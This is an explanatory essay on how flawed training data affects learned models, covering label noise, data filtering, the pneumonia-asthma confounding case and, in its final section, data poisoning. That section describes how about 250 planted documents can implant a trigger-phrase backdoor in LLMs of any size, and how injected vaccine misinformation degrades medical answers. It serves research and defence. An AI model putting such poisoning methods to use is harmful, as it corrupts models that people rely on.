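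*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this puzzled theorists. Networks' ability to fit random labels ruled out a natural explanation for their success on new images, which was that, despite their size, they could in effect represent only fairly simple patterns. If networks can memorise any error, it is surprising that Rolnick's networks did so well when trained on labels that were almost all wrong.

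The results are compatible. Fully random labels in ten classes are wrong 90% of the time, and at exactly that rate there is nothing left to learn. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, their networks still memorised every wrong one, but accuracy on new images declined steadily instead of collapsing. The networks had learned the pattern in the correct labels and stored the wrong ones as exceptions. A stored exception makes the answer wrong for that training image, but apparently does much less harm to the answers for others.

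The two groups also added errors differently. Zhang's group overwrote correct labels, so each increase in error left fewer correct examples, while Rolnick's group kept the correct examples and added wrong ones. Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct examples does more damage than adding wrong ones. In most of their runs, the same image also appeared many times with conflicting labels, which no network could have memorised. This probably made little difference, since they got almost identical results when they put the wrong labels on separate images.

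A developer cannot tell from performance on the training data whether a network has learned anything useful. The network that had learned to recognise photographs and the one that had learned nothing useful both scored 100% on that data. Distinguishing them would take a test set with reliable labels.

### Chess models that beat their teachers

If errors cancel, a learned system should sometimes do better than any of the people who supplied its examples. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), who are not the group that used random labels, tested this with chess in *Transcendence*. They drew on about a billion games that people played on the website Lichess in 2023. They trained three models, each only on games between players whose rating, a measure of playing strength, was at most 1000, 1300 or 1500. Each model had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the next character in the written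 record of a game, without being given the rules or a picture of the board.

How well the models played depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how they choose among possible moves. At a temperature of 1, a model plays each move with the probability it has estimated for that move. Close to 0, it almost always plays the most probable move. At the lowest temperature, the model trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and the one trained on games by players rated up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500.

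Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position, and the other 60% make six different mistakes, 10% each. A model at temperature 1 will find the best move 40% of the time, like the average player. At a temperature near 0, it will find the best move every time, because no single mistake is as common. Zhang and colleagues call this a majority vote, though the best move needs only more votes than any other. They also prove, in a simplified setting, that a model that samples in proportion to its training data cannot outperform the best of its teachers. So the improvement came from choosing moves at a low temperature, and it was possible only because the players made different mistakes.

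The vote mattered most in a few critical positions. The lowest temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. The share of moves that matched the first choice of Stockfish, a strong chess program, rose from 23% to 30%.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. The group's explanation is that a 1000-rated player plays like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but the mistakes that separate a 1500 player from a 2000 player are less random, because stronger players share more of their errors. If 45% of players fall for the same trap and 40% avoid it, a model at low temperature makes that mistake every time. In the positions common enough to measure, stronger players' moves were less varied. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, since most positions after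 about the sixteenth move occur only once in the data.

The strong reading of GIGO fails here, because the output was better than the input. But Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors gives no evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with simulated experts, treats removing errors as one of three ways a model can surpass its sources. The others are selecting the right expert for each problem and generalising beyond what any of the experts knew.

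### Some models cancel errors and others reproduce them

Not every learned system follows the majority of its training examples. In December 2025, Peng and Jin compared several types of system trained on equally corrupted data. They kept the number of correct examples constant, added up to one wrong example for each correct one, and lengthened training so that every model still had the same exposure to the correct examples.

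| Model and task | Measure | Correct data only | Half the data wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model (GPT-2) | Loss on clean text, lower is better | 2.87 | 3.59 |
| Classifier, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 95.3% | 85.4% |
| Classifier, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy | 79.0% | 61.7% |
| Classifier, all of ImageNet | Accuracy | 73.8% | 74.8% |
| Image generator, CIFAR-10 | Images that match the requested class | 94.1% | 40.6% |
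| Image generator, CIFAR-100 | Images that match the requested class | 65.2% | 17.0% |

The classifiers lost less accuracy to errors as the amount of correct data grew. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 45.9%, but on the full set of 1.28 million images it rose slightly, probably because of the longer training.

For the language model, Peng and Jin replaced some tokens, which are words or word fragments, with random ones. When half the tokens were wrong, the model's loss, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next token, rose from 2.87 to 3.59. They describe this increase as modest, but loss is logarithmic, so the model went from the equivalent of choosing among about 18 equally likely tokens to about 36. It had still learned a great deal of English, since pure guessing would give a loss of nearly 11. But at the highest level of corruption, training failed until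 they made the batches twelve times larger.

The image generators did far worse, and simple arithmetic explains much of the difference. These were diffusion models, which learn to turn random dots into a picture of a requested class. If half the pictures labelled "cat" show something else, a generator that faithfully reproduces its data will draw a cat about half the time when asked for one. With clean data, 94.1% of the generated pictures matched the requested class. Half of that is 47%, not far from the observed 40.6%. With one wrong label for every ten correct ones, the expected figure is ten elevenths of 94.1%, or 85.5%, and the observed figure was 84.2%. The pictures remained about as realistic as before.

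A classifier outputs the most probable class, so a minority of scattered errors doesn't show up in its output. A generator samples from the whole range of its training data, including the errors, as a chess model does at temperature 1. The CIFAR-10 generator drew pictures wrongly at about the same rate as its training pictures were mislabelled, so the strong reading of GIGO is close to correct in that case. On CIFAR-100, the output was considerably worse than the input.

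Random tokens and labels also cancel out more easily than the errors that people and programs usually make. In another test, Peng and Jin used a half-trained model to write flawed translations and summaries, then mixed them into the training data for new models. When half the target texts were flawed, loss rose by 31.5% for translation but only 17.9% for summaries. They attribute the difference to the source texts, since a news article gives a model much more information than a single sentence does.

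### Unfiltered web text

LLM developers have long assumed that they must clean their text before training a model on it. Most of this text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages full of advertisements, menus, repeated phrases and fragments. One widely used cleaned version keeps about 1% of the archive.

Subramanyam and colleagues treat text of poor quality as equivalent to a smaller amount of good text. They extend a standard formula for the loss of a language model,

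L = A/N^α + B/(D^β Q^γ) + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and Q the quality of the text, from just above 0 to 1. The remaining letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments. Adding junk raises D but lowers Q, so the formula alone does not tell a developer whether to throw it away.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (May 2026), Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto tested this directly. They drew a random pool of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and applied five filters to it.

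| Filter | What it keeps | Share of the pool left |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with at least two common English words such as "the" | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Pages without too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% |
| English | Pages that a classifier scores as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass all of these and similar filters | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages that are not duplicates and that a classifier rates as high quality | 2.1% |

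They then trained models from scratch on the pool and on each filtered version. Across the study, the models ranged from 15 million to 7 billion parameters. They wanted the best result each dataset could give, however much compute it took, so they trained on the same text many times. They measured loss on three other collections: a cleaned web corpus, educational pages and machine-written educational text, so the test favoured good prose.

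The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better with filtering. Even after 100 billion tokens, it did worse when trained on the unfiltered pool than on any of the first four filtered sets, and it showed no sign of catching up. Larger models also started out worse on the pool, but later in training their loss fell below that of models trained on filtered text. The larger the model, the earlier this happened. From 330 million parameters upwards, training on the unfiltered pool eventually beat all five filters. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the pool.

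The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, which may be too few for a large model however good they are. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text, and the pool still produced the better model. But scarcity is part of the explanation, since every filter discards some useful text along with the junk, and a model that has gone over the remaining pages dozens of times learns little more from them.

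They next added two kinds of junk: random strings, made from a vocabulary of 10,000 invented "words" of three to eight random letters, and additional web pages with the words of each page shuffled. The mixture with the most shuffled text had eight times as much of it as ordinary text. Both kinds harmed the smallest model. As the models grew, the loss of those trained with random strings approached that of models trained on the pool alone, and shuffled text began to help. With 330 million parameters, models trained on most of the shuffled mixtures overtook the model trained on the pool alone after about 11 billion tokens. Only the model trained with the most shuffled text had not yet done so when training stopped.

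Shuffled pages help because they keep some information. If someone scrambles "The capital of France is Paris", the words "France" and "Paris" still occur together. The remaining damage was at the first word of a page, where the model trained with shuffled text lost its advantage because it couldn't yet tell whether the page would be in order.

### Why size matters, and how far the result reaches

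Mohri and colleagues explain the role of size by capacity. A large model, they suggest, can handle junk in parts of itself that don't interfere with the parts that handle good text. They prove a version of this for a very simple model that multiplies its input by a table of numbers. The rank of the table, r, limits how many independent patterns it can represent. If the data contain patterns of strength σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from strongest to weakest, the smallest possible error is

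σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + noise.

With rank r, the model keeps the r strongest patterns and loses the rest. Suppose good text contains two patterns of strength 5 and 2, and junk contains one of strength 3. A model of rank 2 keeps the 5 and the 3, so the junk displaces a useful pattern and the error rises by 2² = 4. A model of rank 3 keeps all three, so the junk does no harm. The proof assumes that inputs from different sources are completely separable, which is reasonable for random strings and ordinary prose.

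We can't assume that a model will recognise false statements as junk when they look just like true ones. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model trained on enough copies of "The capital of France is Copenhagen" will learn the wrong capital. No amount of capacity would help, because nothing in the sentence marks it as junk. Such sentences are the text equivalent of 3s labelled 8.

They give a second formula for this situation. Suppose a model's probability for an answer is simply the share of relevant training passages that give that answer. If a fraction P of the passages are right, and a filter keeps a fraction a of the right ones and b of the wrong ones, the share that is right after filtering is

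P/(P + (1 − P)b/a).

Filtering helps only if it keeps a smaller fraction of the wrong passages than of the right ones. If 60% of the passages are right, a filter that keeps half of the right ones and a tenth of the wrong ones raises that share to 88%. A very strict filter that keeps 2% of the right ones and 4% of the wrong ones lowers it from 60% to 43%. A filter that selects for polished writing could easily do this on a subject where the false pages are better written.

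To find out how common false statements are, researchers searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions in four subjects and had a language model judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. On medical genetics, an average of 2.80 pages per question supported it and 0.23 contradicted it. On world religions, the figures were 5.89 and 0. Most pages did neither. This is reassuring about textbook facts, but the search covered only a few subjects, chosen partly because their keywords are rare. It is weak evidence about topics where false beliefs are widespread, and no evidence about documents that someone plants deliberately.

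Applying these findings to the largest LLMs requires a long extrapolation. Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison between the pool and RefinedWeb with pools of up to 10 billion tokens. A 1-billion-parameter model needed about one pass over the smallest pool before unfiltered text outperformed RefinedWeb, three over a pool of 2 billion tokens and ten over the largest. With an 80-million-parameter model, unfiltered text never overtook RefinedWeb on the largest pool. They project that unfiltered text would outperform filtered text on the full archive of 240 trillion tokens at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far, and ten times the amount expected by 2030 in a forecast they cite. Two ways of fitting the trend gave nearly the same number, but the archive is 24,000 times larger than the largest pool.

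Below that scale, junk still does harm. Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important wherever computing power is the limit. Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, trained models of 160 million and 1 billion parameters with a fixed budget, so every sequence of random tokens replaced real text. Loss rose with the amount of noise. First training the models briefly on artificial sequences with some regular structure reduced the harm. After this warm-up of 65 million tokens, the larger model needed up to 49% less ordinary text to reach the same loss. During noisy training, the warmed-up models gradually gave less weight to corrupted tokens when predicting other corrupted tokens.

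### Junk text for a finished model

A study from October 2025 seems to contradict the case for unfiltered text. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) further trained four finished LLMs, with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, on posts from Twitter, now X. Their main definition of junk was a short, popular post, with fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, replies and shares, regardless of its truth or style. The control posts had more than 100 tokens and no such reactions. Each set had about 1.22 million tokens, far fewer than the trillions on which developers train LLMs. Every model then had the same short training in following instructions.

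The group varied the share of junk in the training data for one model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They then tested the model on school science questions with written reasoning, on finding information in long texts, and on harmful requests.

| Share of junk | Science questions | Long texts | Risk score on harmful requests, lower is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| No posts at all | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
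| 0% (control posts only) | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Most of the wrong answers to science questions came from skipped reasoning, and after junk training 84% of the failures had no reasoning at all. This fault partly resembled the training data, because a model trained on very short posts gave very short answers. But length was not the whole cause. When Xing and colleagues selected posts by popularity alone, the junk model scored 16.6 points below its control on the science questions, compared with 10.0 points when they selected by length alone. Junk training also made models more willing to help with harmful requests, a fault that doesn't obviously resemble short, popular posts. The group presents its work as going beyond "garbage in, garbage out" because popularity is not normally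 a measure of quality.

Some of the damage came from further training on posts of any kind, since the control posts alone lowered the science score by 5 points. On a personality test, the model's psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 39.7 after training on the control posts and to 75.7 after training on the junk. The group also tried defining junk as sensational or superficial content, and found smaller and less regular effects. Under that definition, models trained on a mixture with only 20% good posts did as well on the science questions as models trained on good posts alone. The group calls the work a pilot study, and it covers one website and four fairly small models.

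The two studies differ more in design than in findings. Mohri and colleagues trained models from scratch, with junk and good text mixed throughout, and tested whether adding junk to a fixed amount of good text made the best achievable model worse. Good text was always present to counteract the junk, and training went on long enough for a large model to separate the two. Xing and colleagues started with models that could already reason and follow instructions. At the highest dose they trained them only on junk, so every step moved the parameters in the same general direction. In this respect the junk acted like a systematic error, although the posts need not have contained false statements. The 20% mixture, which is closer to Mohri's conditions, did almost no additional harm.

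The studies also measured different things. Loss on web text measures how well a model predicts words. It may barely reflect whether the model writes out its reasoning before answering a question, which developers teach it to do late in training and with relatively little data.

Further training repaired only part of the damage. Xing and colleagues gave the damaged Llama model up to 50,000 examples of instructions with good answers, 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, and separately tried training it on clean web text. The best repaired model still scored 17.3 points below the original on the science questions and 9 points below it on long texts. The damaged model could correct many flaws in its answers when a stronger model pointed them out, but its answers got worse when it used its own criticism. Unlike a bad rule in XCON, the posts' influence is spread over 8 billion parameters, and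 the only sure way to remove it is to go back to a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the junk.

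## Accurate records, wrong lesson: the pneumonia model and asthma

A model can learn something false from accurate records, as well as from wrong labels or junk text. In the 1990s, a group based at the University of Pittsburgh trained several models on hospital records that were, as far as anyone knows, accurate. The models learned that pneumonia is less dangerous for people who have asthma, when it is actually more dangerous. A hospital that followed the models could have sent patients with asthma home when they needed intensive care.

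### The rule about asthma

The group wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, which costs much less than hospital care. Its members included Bruce Buchanan, one of MYCIN's builders, and Greg Cooper, who had helped to test MYCIN's certainty factors. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes the group's data on 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. For each patient, the group used 46 facts, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results and whether the patient had asthma, and a label showing whether the patient died in hospital, as about 11% did.

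The group trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Among the roughly 30% of test patients each model rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% had died. The models' error rates were all within one percentage point of each other.

One of the eight was a rule learner, a program that searches records for if-then rules. One rule in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) predicts low risk if the patient is under 23 and the oxygen pressure in the blood is above 47.5. The rules look like MYCIN's, and each has a certainty factor, but the program computes them from the records instead of getting them from a physician.

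Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* recounts how Richard Ambrosino was training the rule learner one night when he noticed a rule that classed patients with a history of asthma as low-risk. He showed it to his colleague Rich Caruana. Neither thought it made sense, and they took it to the group's doctors. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they were less likely to die than other patients. The rule correctly described what had happened to asthmatics in hospital but was wrong about what would happen to them at home.

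### A worked example

The published papers don't give death rates for asthmatics under different kinds of care, so the figures here are invented. Suppose intensive care greatly reduces asthmatics' risk of dying, and ordinary care works equally well at home and on a hospital ward.

| Patients | Deaths under ordinary care | Deaths under intensive care | Deaths in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with asthma | 20% | 5% | 5% (all had intensive care) |
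| 9,000 others | 10% | – | 10% (all had ordinary care) |

The records accurately show 50 deaths among the asthmatics and 900 among the others. A model trained on them estimates an asthmatic's risk at 5%. If the hospital sends home every patient with an estimated risk below 8%, all the asthmatics go home. Their risk then rises to 20%, and 200 of them die instead of 50.

In a model like the bank's, the weight for asthma would be −0.75. It would have to be +0.81 to give the correct risk at home, so the weight is about the right size but has the wrong sign. As with the 3s labelled 8, neither more records nor a test on new patients would expose the mistake, because the asthmatics in them also had intensive care and did well.

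This is confounding by treatment, in which the effect of the care is mixed up with the effect of the disease. How badly it misleads depends on how consistently doctors give the care. If a fraction c of the asthmatics had received intensive care, their recorded death rate would be 20 − 15c per cent. Asthma would seem to make no difference if two-thirds of them had received it, and would seem protective only if more had.

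None of the 46 facts recorded the treatment a patient later received, so the models could not separate the two effects, and the doctors' explanation is hard to check from the same data. Admission decisions may also have contributed. Everyone in the records had been admitted to hospital, and doctors may admit an asthmatic with mild pneumonia when they would send another patient home. The asthmatics in the records would then have been less ill to begin with.

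### Why the group did not use the neural network

Caruana and colleagues compare models by AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

They report that on one set of patients the neural network scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, the method of the bank's simple model. That set was a later group of 2,287 patients, not the 14,199 hospital patients. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) used it in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* to train models to predict severe complications and certain emergency admissions to intensive care as well as death. On the 14,199 patients, the network was ahead by only about 0.02.

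The group would have lost less than even the larger gap suggests if it had chosen a model that people could read. On the 2,287 patients, the rule learner scored 0.851 and the best network 0.863, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Logistic regression scored 0.829 when trained on 800 cases but 0.774 when trained on the full 1,601, possibly because of how the group selected variables.

The group still considered the network the strongest candidate for a clinical trial, but then rejected it as too risky for real patients. Its members assumed that the network had found the same asthma pattern as the rule learner. They knew several ways to deal with that fault, such as retraining without the asthmatics, but they worried that the network might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see among its several hundred parameters. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example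 of pregnant women, who might also appear to be at low risk because they receive especially thorough care. The group chose to proceed only with models that people could understand, such as logistic regression. That model had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but a person could find the weight and change it.

The group could have tested the network for the asthma fault by entering the same patient twice, with and without asthma, but someone would have had to think of asthma first. Testing each of the 46 facts this way is easy enough, but they form 1,035 pairs and far more combinations of three or four.

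### Finding and repairing the fault

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a type of model that people can read but that is more flexible than logistic regression. It computes a risk score

s = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

and converts s into a probability in the same way as the bank's model. Each f is a curve that the program fits to the data, so a doctor can look at a graph of how risk changes with age or temperature. The pneumonia model had 46 such terms for single facts and 10 for pairs. It scored 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a later talk on the work, says that this matched the best neural networks from the 1990s.

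The asthma term again showed a lower risk. Caruana and colleagues suggest either deleting the term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. In the invented example, deleting it would give asthmatics the same 10% risk as everyone else, which is half their risk at home. Redrawing it correctly requires the 20% figure, which a doctor would have to estimate because no record contains it. Removing asthma from the data and training again isn't safe either, because wheezing and chronic lung disease are also among the 46 facts, and a new model could use them to identify many of the same patients.

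The graphs also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk of death, two patterns the original group had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive treatment, but had not confirmed it.

In slides for a 2017 talk, Caruana describes an imaginary model that scores 0.95 after training on data from a million patients, and asks whether it is safe to use. He says it is not, unless a human expert can understand and edit it first. This seems a reasonable minimum, though it may not be enough. The asthma rule attracted attention because it was absurd, and a false pattern that matched doctors' expectations would probably have gone unnoticed. An expert might also delete a pattern that is surprising but true. For example, the pneumonia model's graph for age has small jumps in risk at 67 and 86. Caruana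 and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the jump at 67 and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, but the jump at 86 could also be an accident of the fitting. They can't tell from the graph which explanation is right.

### Shortcuts

The asthma pattern is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but not where the system is used. Another shortcut in the pneumonia records involves the blood test for urea nitrogen, which can reveal kidney damage. The database recorded a zero when the result was normal and also when nobody ordered the test. The model assigns a lower risk to patients with a zero, and Caruana and colleagues take this to mean that doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy. If so, the model relies partly on a doctor's judgement rather than on the patient's blood, and it would lose that information in a hospital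 that tests everyone.

Images allow many more shortcuts because they contain details that nobody chose to record. Suppose, again with invented figures, that developers train a model to detect pneumonia on 1,000 chest X-rays from a large hospital, where 40% of the patients have it, and 1,000 from a small clinic, where 5% do. Every label is correct, but only the hospital's technicians place a metal marker in the corner of each film. A model that used only the marker would assign a risk of 40% to every hospital film and 5% to every clinic film.

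On new films from the same two places, this model would have an AUC of 0.75, which looks like moderate skill. On films from either place alone, it would score 0.5, the same as guessing. A real model would probably also learn something about lungs, so its score would fall less sharply and the problem would be harder to notice. The developers would have to test the model on each place's films separately, or on films from somewhere else, to discover the shortcut.

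A shortcut, like a systematic error in labels, doesn't average out when developers add more examples from the same places. Cleaning the data wouldn't remove it either, because no label here is wrong.

### Were the records garbage for this purpose?

A defender of GIGO could argue, with some justification, that the pneumonia records were garbage for deciding whom to send home. The company that compiled them mainly wanted to compare hospitals' death rates after allowing for how ill their patients were. The records could serve that purpose well, and they could also be used to predict how many pneumonia patients would die in hospital if doctors went on treating them as before. But they covered only people in hospital, so they had no information about what happens to asthmatics at home.

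The group had recognised this weakness in general terms. In 1995, Ambrosino and colleagues warned that a model for choosing home treatment should ideally learn from patients treated at home as well as those treated in hospital. Two years later, Cooper and colleagues stated that their models assumed a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They added that the ideal data would come from randomly assigning patients to home or hospital, which would be unethical because some seriously ill people would be sent home.

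People could see a danger in advance, but only because they knew who was in the records and what decision the model was for. They could have checked every entry against the patient's chart and found nothing wrong. If the quality of data depends on how they are used, inspecting the data alone cannot establish it. Even so, no one could tell from the group's general warning that asthmatics were the patients at risk.

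The defence also makes GIGO harder to test. If a bad result is enough to prove that the input was garbage, no result can refute the principle, and it gives no guidance before the result appears. The asthma case is a counterexample to the strong reading, since no record was false, but it is consistent with the weak reading because the most important information was missing, as with MYCIN's advice on cholera.

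Better data reduced the problem but did not remove it. The 2,287 patients in the later study included people treated at home. Of the 686 used for testing, following the network would have meant sending 394 home, and 5 of these (1.3%) had a severe outcome. Doctors had actually sent 280 home, and 5 of those (1.8%) had a severe outcome. Cooper and colleagues estimated that following the network could save almost $1.5 billion a year in the United States. But 132 of the 394 had been treated in hospital, and the estimate rests on the assumption that they would have done equally well at home. That assumption fails for asthmatics. The researchers thought it more plausible for patients at such low risk, but they called the results preliminary and said that an experiment would have to confirm them.

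They also cite a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients in which some doctors could see a mortality model's predictions. The predictions reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients. This is better evidence that a model is fit for use than any check of its training data, because it shows what happens when doctors act on the predictions.

### Would a specialist have made the same mistake?

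A lung specialist writing rules for an expert system would almost certainly not have written that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Her own experience might resemble the records, since most of her asthmatic patients would have recovered, but she would know that she had sent them to intensive care, and why. She would write a rule about what to do, such as "if the patient has asthma, admit", rather than a summary of who survived.

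The group could have given a learned system some of this knowledge by training it to predict where doctors treated each patient instead of who died. The model would probably have learned to admit asthmatics, but it would also have learned to copy doctors' unnecessary admissions, which the project was trying to reduce. Death was a sensible label for finding patients who did not need to be admitted, but it did not show which patients had survived because doctors were cautious.

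The specialist's advantage depends on knowing the cause. When doctors give a new drug mainly to their healthier patients, it may seem to work even if it does nothing, and a specialist who trusted that experience would write a false rule in good faith. Specialists can also give sound rules the wrong weights. In the pneumonia project, medical experts divided measurements such as age into ranges for the simpler models, and Caruana and colleagues found that curves fitted directly to the data predicted deaths slightly better. The data were a better guide than the experts to how risk changes with age among hospital patients, but the experts knew what would happen to an asthmatic who wasn't admitted.

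## A few planted documents: data poisoning

In data poisoning, unlike in the case of the pneumonia models, someone deliberately plants material in training data to change what a model does. LLMs are exposed to it because developers train them largely on text from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. On the strong reading of GIGO, a little planted text should do a little harm, and an attacker should need more of it as the training data grow. Researchers used to assume this too, and described attacks by the share of the data that the attacker controlled, for example 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, or roughly 2,000 books.

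### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reports a test of this assumption by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They trained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the larger models were trained on far more ordinary text. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through each model's training text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. They trained three models for each combination of settings, 72 in all.

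The planted documents taught the model a harmless fault, which was to produce gibberish after one particular phrase and write normally otherwise. Researchers call this kind of hidden behaviour a backdoor, and the phrase that sets it off a trigger. The group measured the gibberish by its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step. A rise of 50 after the trigger already means noticeably worse text.

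The backdoor worked at no model size with 100 planted documents, but at every size with 250, and perplexity then rose by more than 200. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
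| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The share of poisoned documents did not decide the outcome. The smallest model's share was about 22 times that of the largest, yet its text deteriorated least with 250 documents. With 500, the four sizes were hard to tell apart. Halving or doubling the amount of ordinary text also made little difference.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with another fault, a switch from English to German. They took three versions of Pythia, an openly available model with 6.9 billion parameters, from after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of its original training. When they trained each version on altered text, it learned the switch after about four batches, even though the last version had been trained on four times as much ordinary text as the first.

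Fine-tuning gave a similar result. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, between 50 and 90 planted examples produced the switch more than 80% of the time, whether the whole set contained 1,000 examples or 100,000. The formula that the group fitted to these runs gives the success rate for k planted examples among n as

(2/n)^(0.9^k).

By this formula, a set 100 times as large needs only about a sixth more planted examples to reach 80%. Other formulas would fit nearly as well, so the exact figure is uncertain, but any formula that fits must depend only weakly on n.

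### Why ordinary text does not dilute planted text

The bank's simple model shows how a fixed number of bad examples can be enough to poison it. Training changes each parameter by η(y − p)x, so a record in which x is 0 leaves that parameter unchanged. Suppose the application form has a box that genuine applicants never tick, and the records include some false ones for poor applicants who ticked it and supposedly repaid. Each false record raises the parameter for the box, and no genuine record lowers it again because x is 0 in all of them.

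If the genuine records hold the other parameters steady and η is 0.1, about 65 false records raise the estimate for a poor applicant who ticks the box from 20% to 80%. This number is the same whether the bank has 10,000 genuine records or 10 million. Sixty-five wrong labels scattered at random among 10,000 would have almost no effect. Testing on genuine applications would not reveal the problem, because no genuine applicant ticks the box.

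The planted documents probably worked in much the same way. They all taught the same response to a phrase that ordinary text hardly ever contains, so nothing else in the training data showed the model what should follow it. Random junk lacks this consistency, and correct examples on the same point usually outweigh it. In the formula that Mohri and colleagues gave for conflicting passages, the model's answer depends on the share of *relevant* passages that are wrong. For the trigger phrase, that share was close to 100% in every model, however much unrelated text the training data contained.

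*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) offers a mathematical account, for a very small model consisting of a single artificial neuron, of how strong a trigger must be to work when planted examples make up a given share of the data. If the share falls by a factor of 10,000, the trigger must be 100 times as strong in a model whose features are fixed in advance, but only 10 times as strong in a model that learns its own features, because that model develops a detector for the trigger. The required strength still rises as the share falls, so this explains a weak dependence on the share rather than none. The result suggests that the ability to learn features, which makes neural networks useful, also makes them easier to poison.

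The share does matter for a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on text with much larger shares of corrupted tokens and tested them on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed

Δ ≈ Cεᵃ,

where ε is the corrupted share and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Here the damage grows with the share, much as the strong reading suggests, although not in simple proportion. A backdoor has almost no effect on this kind of average. When Souly and colleagues gave a poisoned Pythia model eight standard tests of language and reasoning, none of its scores differed from those of the clean model by more than one percentage point.

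### False medical text

A false medical statement in good prose is harder to recognise than gibberish. Alber, Yang and colleagues at New York University studied the effect of training models on such statements in a 2025 paper in *Nature Medicine*. TechSpot reports that they used The Pile, a widely used training dataset, and chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. They replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text with misinformation, in one field at a time. Models trained on the altered text produced more misinformation on the chosen topics and more harmful content on other medical subjects.

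The group then used less misinformation. In the smallest case that Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* describes, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, and harmful content increased by 4.8%. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of this model's answers contained incorrect information, but the increase is the more useful figure because a model trained on the original text would also make mistakes.

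The planted articles were only 0.001% of the training data, but they were probably a much larger share of its text about vaccines. The 60 topics together appeared in about 4.5% of The Pile's documents, an average of 0.075% for each topic. If vaccines were a typical topic, the planted articles made up roughly 1% of the training text on the subject. The rest was ordinary writing, much of it presumably accurate, which could counteract them. This may be why the model became somewhat worse instead of giving false answers every time, though the two studies differ in too many ways for a firm comparison.

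The medical researchers assumed that the number of planted articles needed grows in proportion to the training data. They estimated that a similar attack on LLaMA 2, a model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, would take 40,000 articles, or 20 times as many for 20 times as much text. If Souly and colleagues' result carried over to medical claims, far fewer would be enough. It may not carry over, because a larger collection also contains more articles that are accurate on the same subject, and neither experiment tested this.

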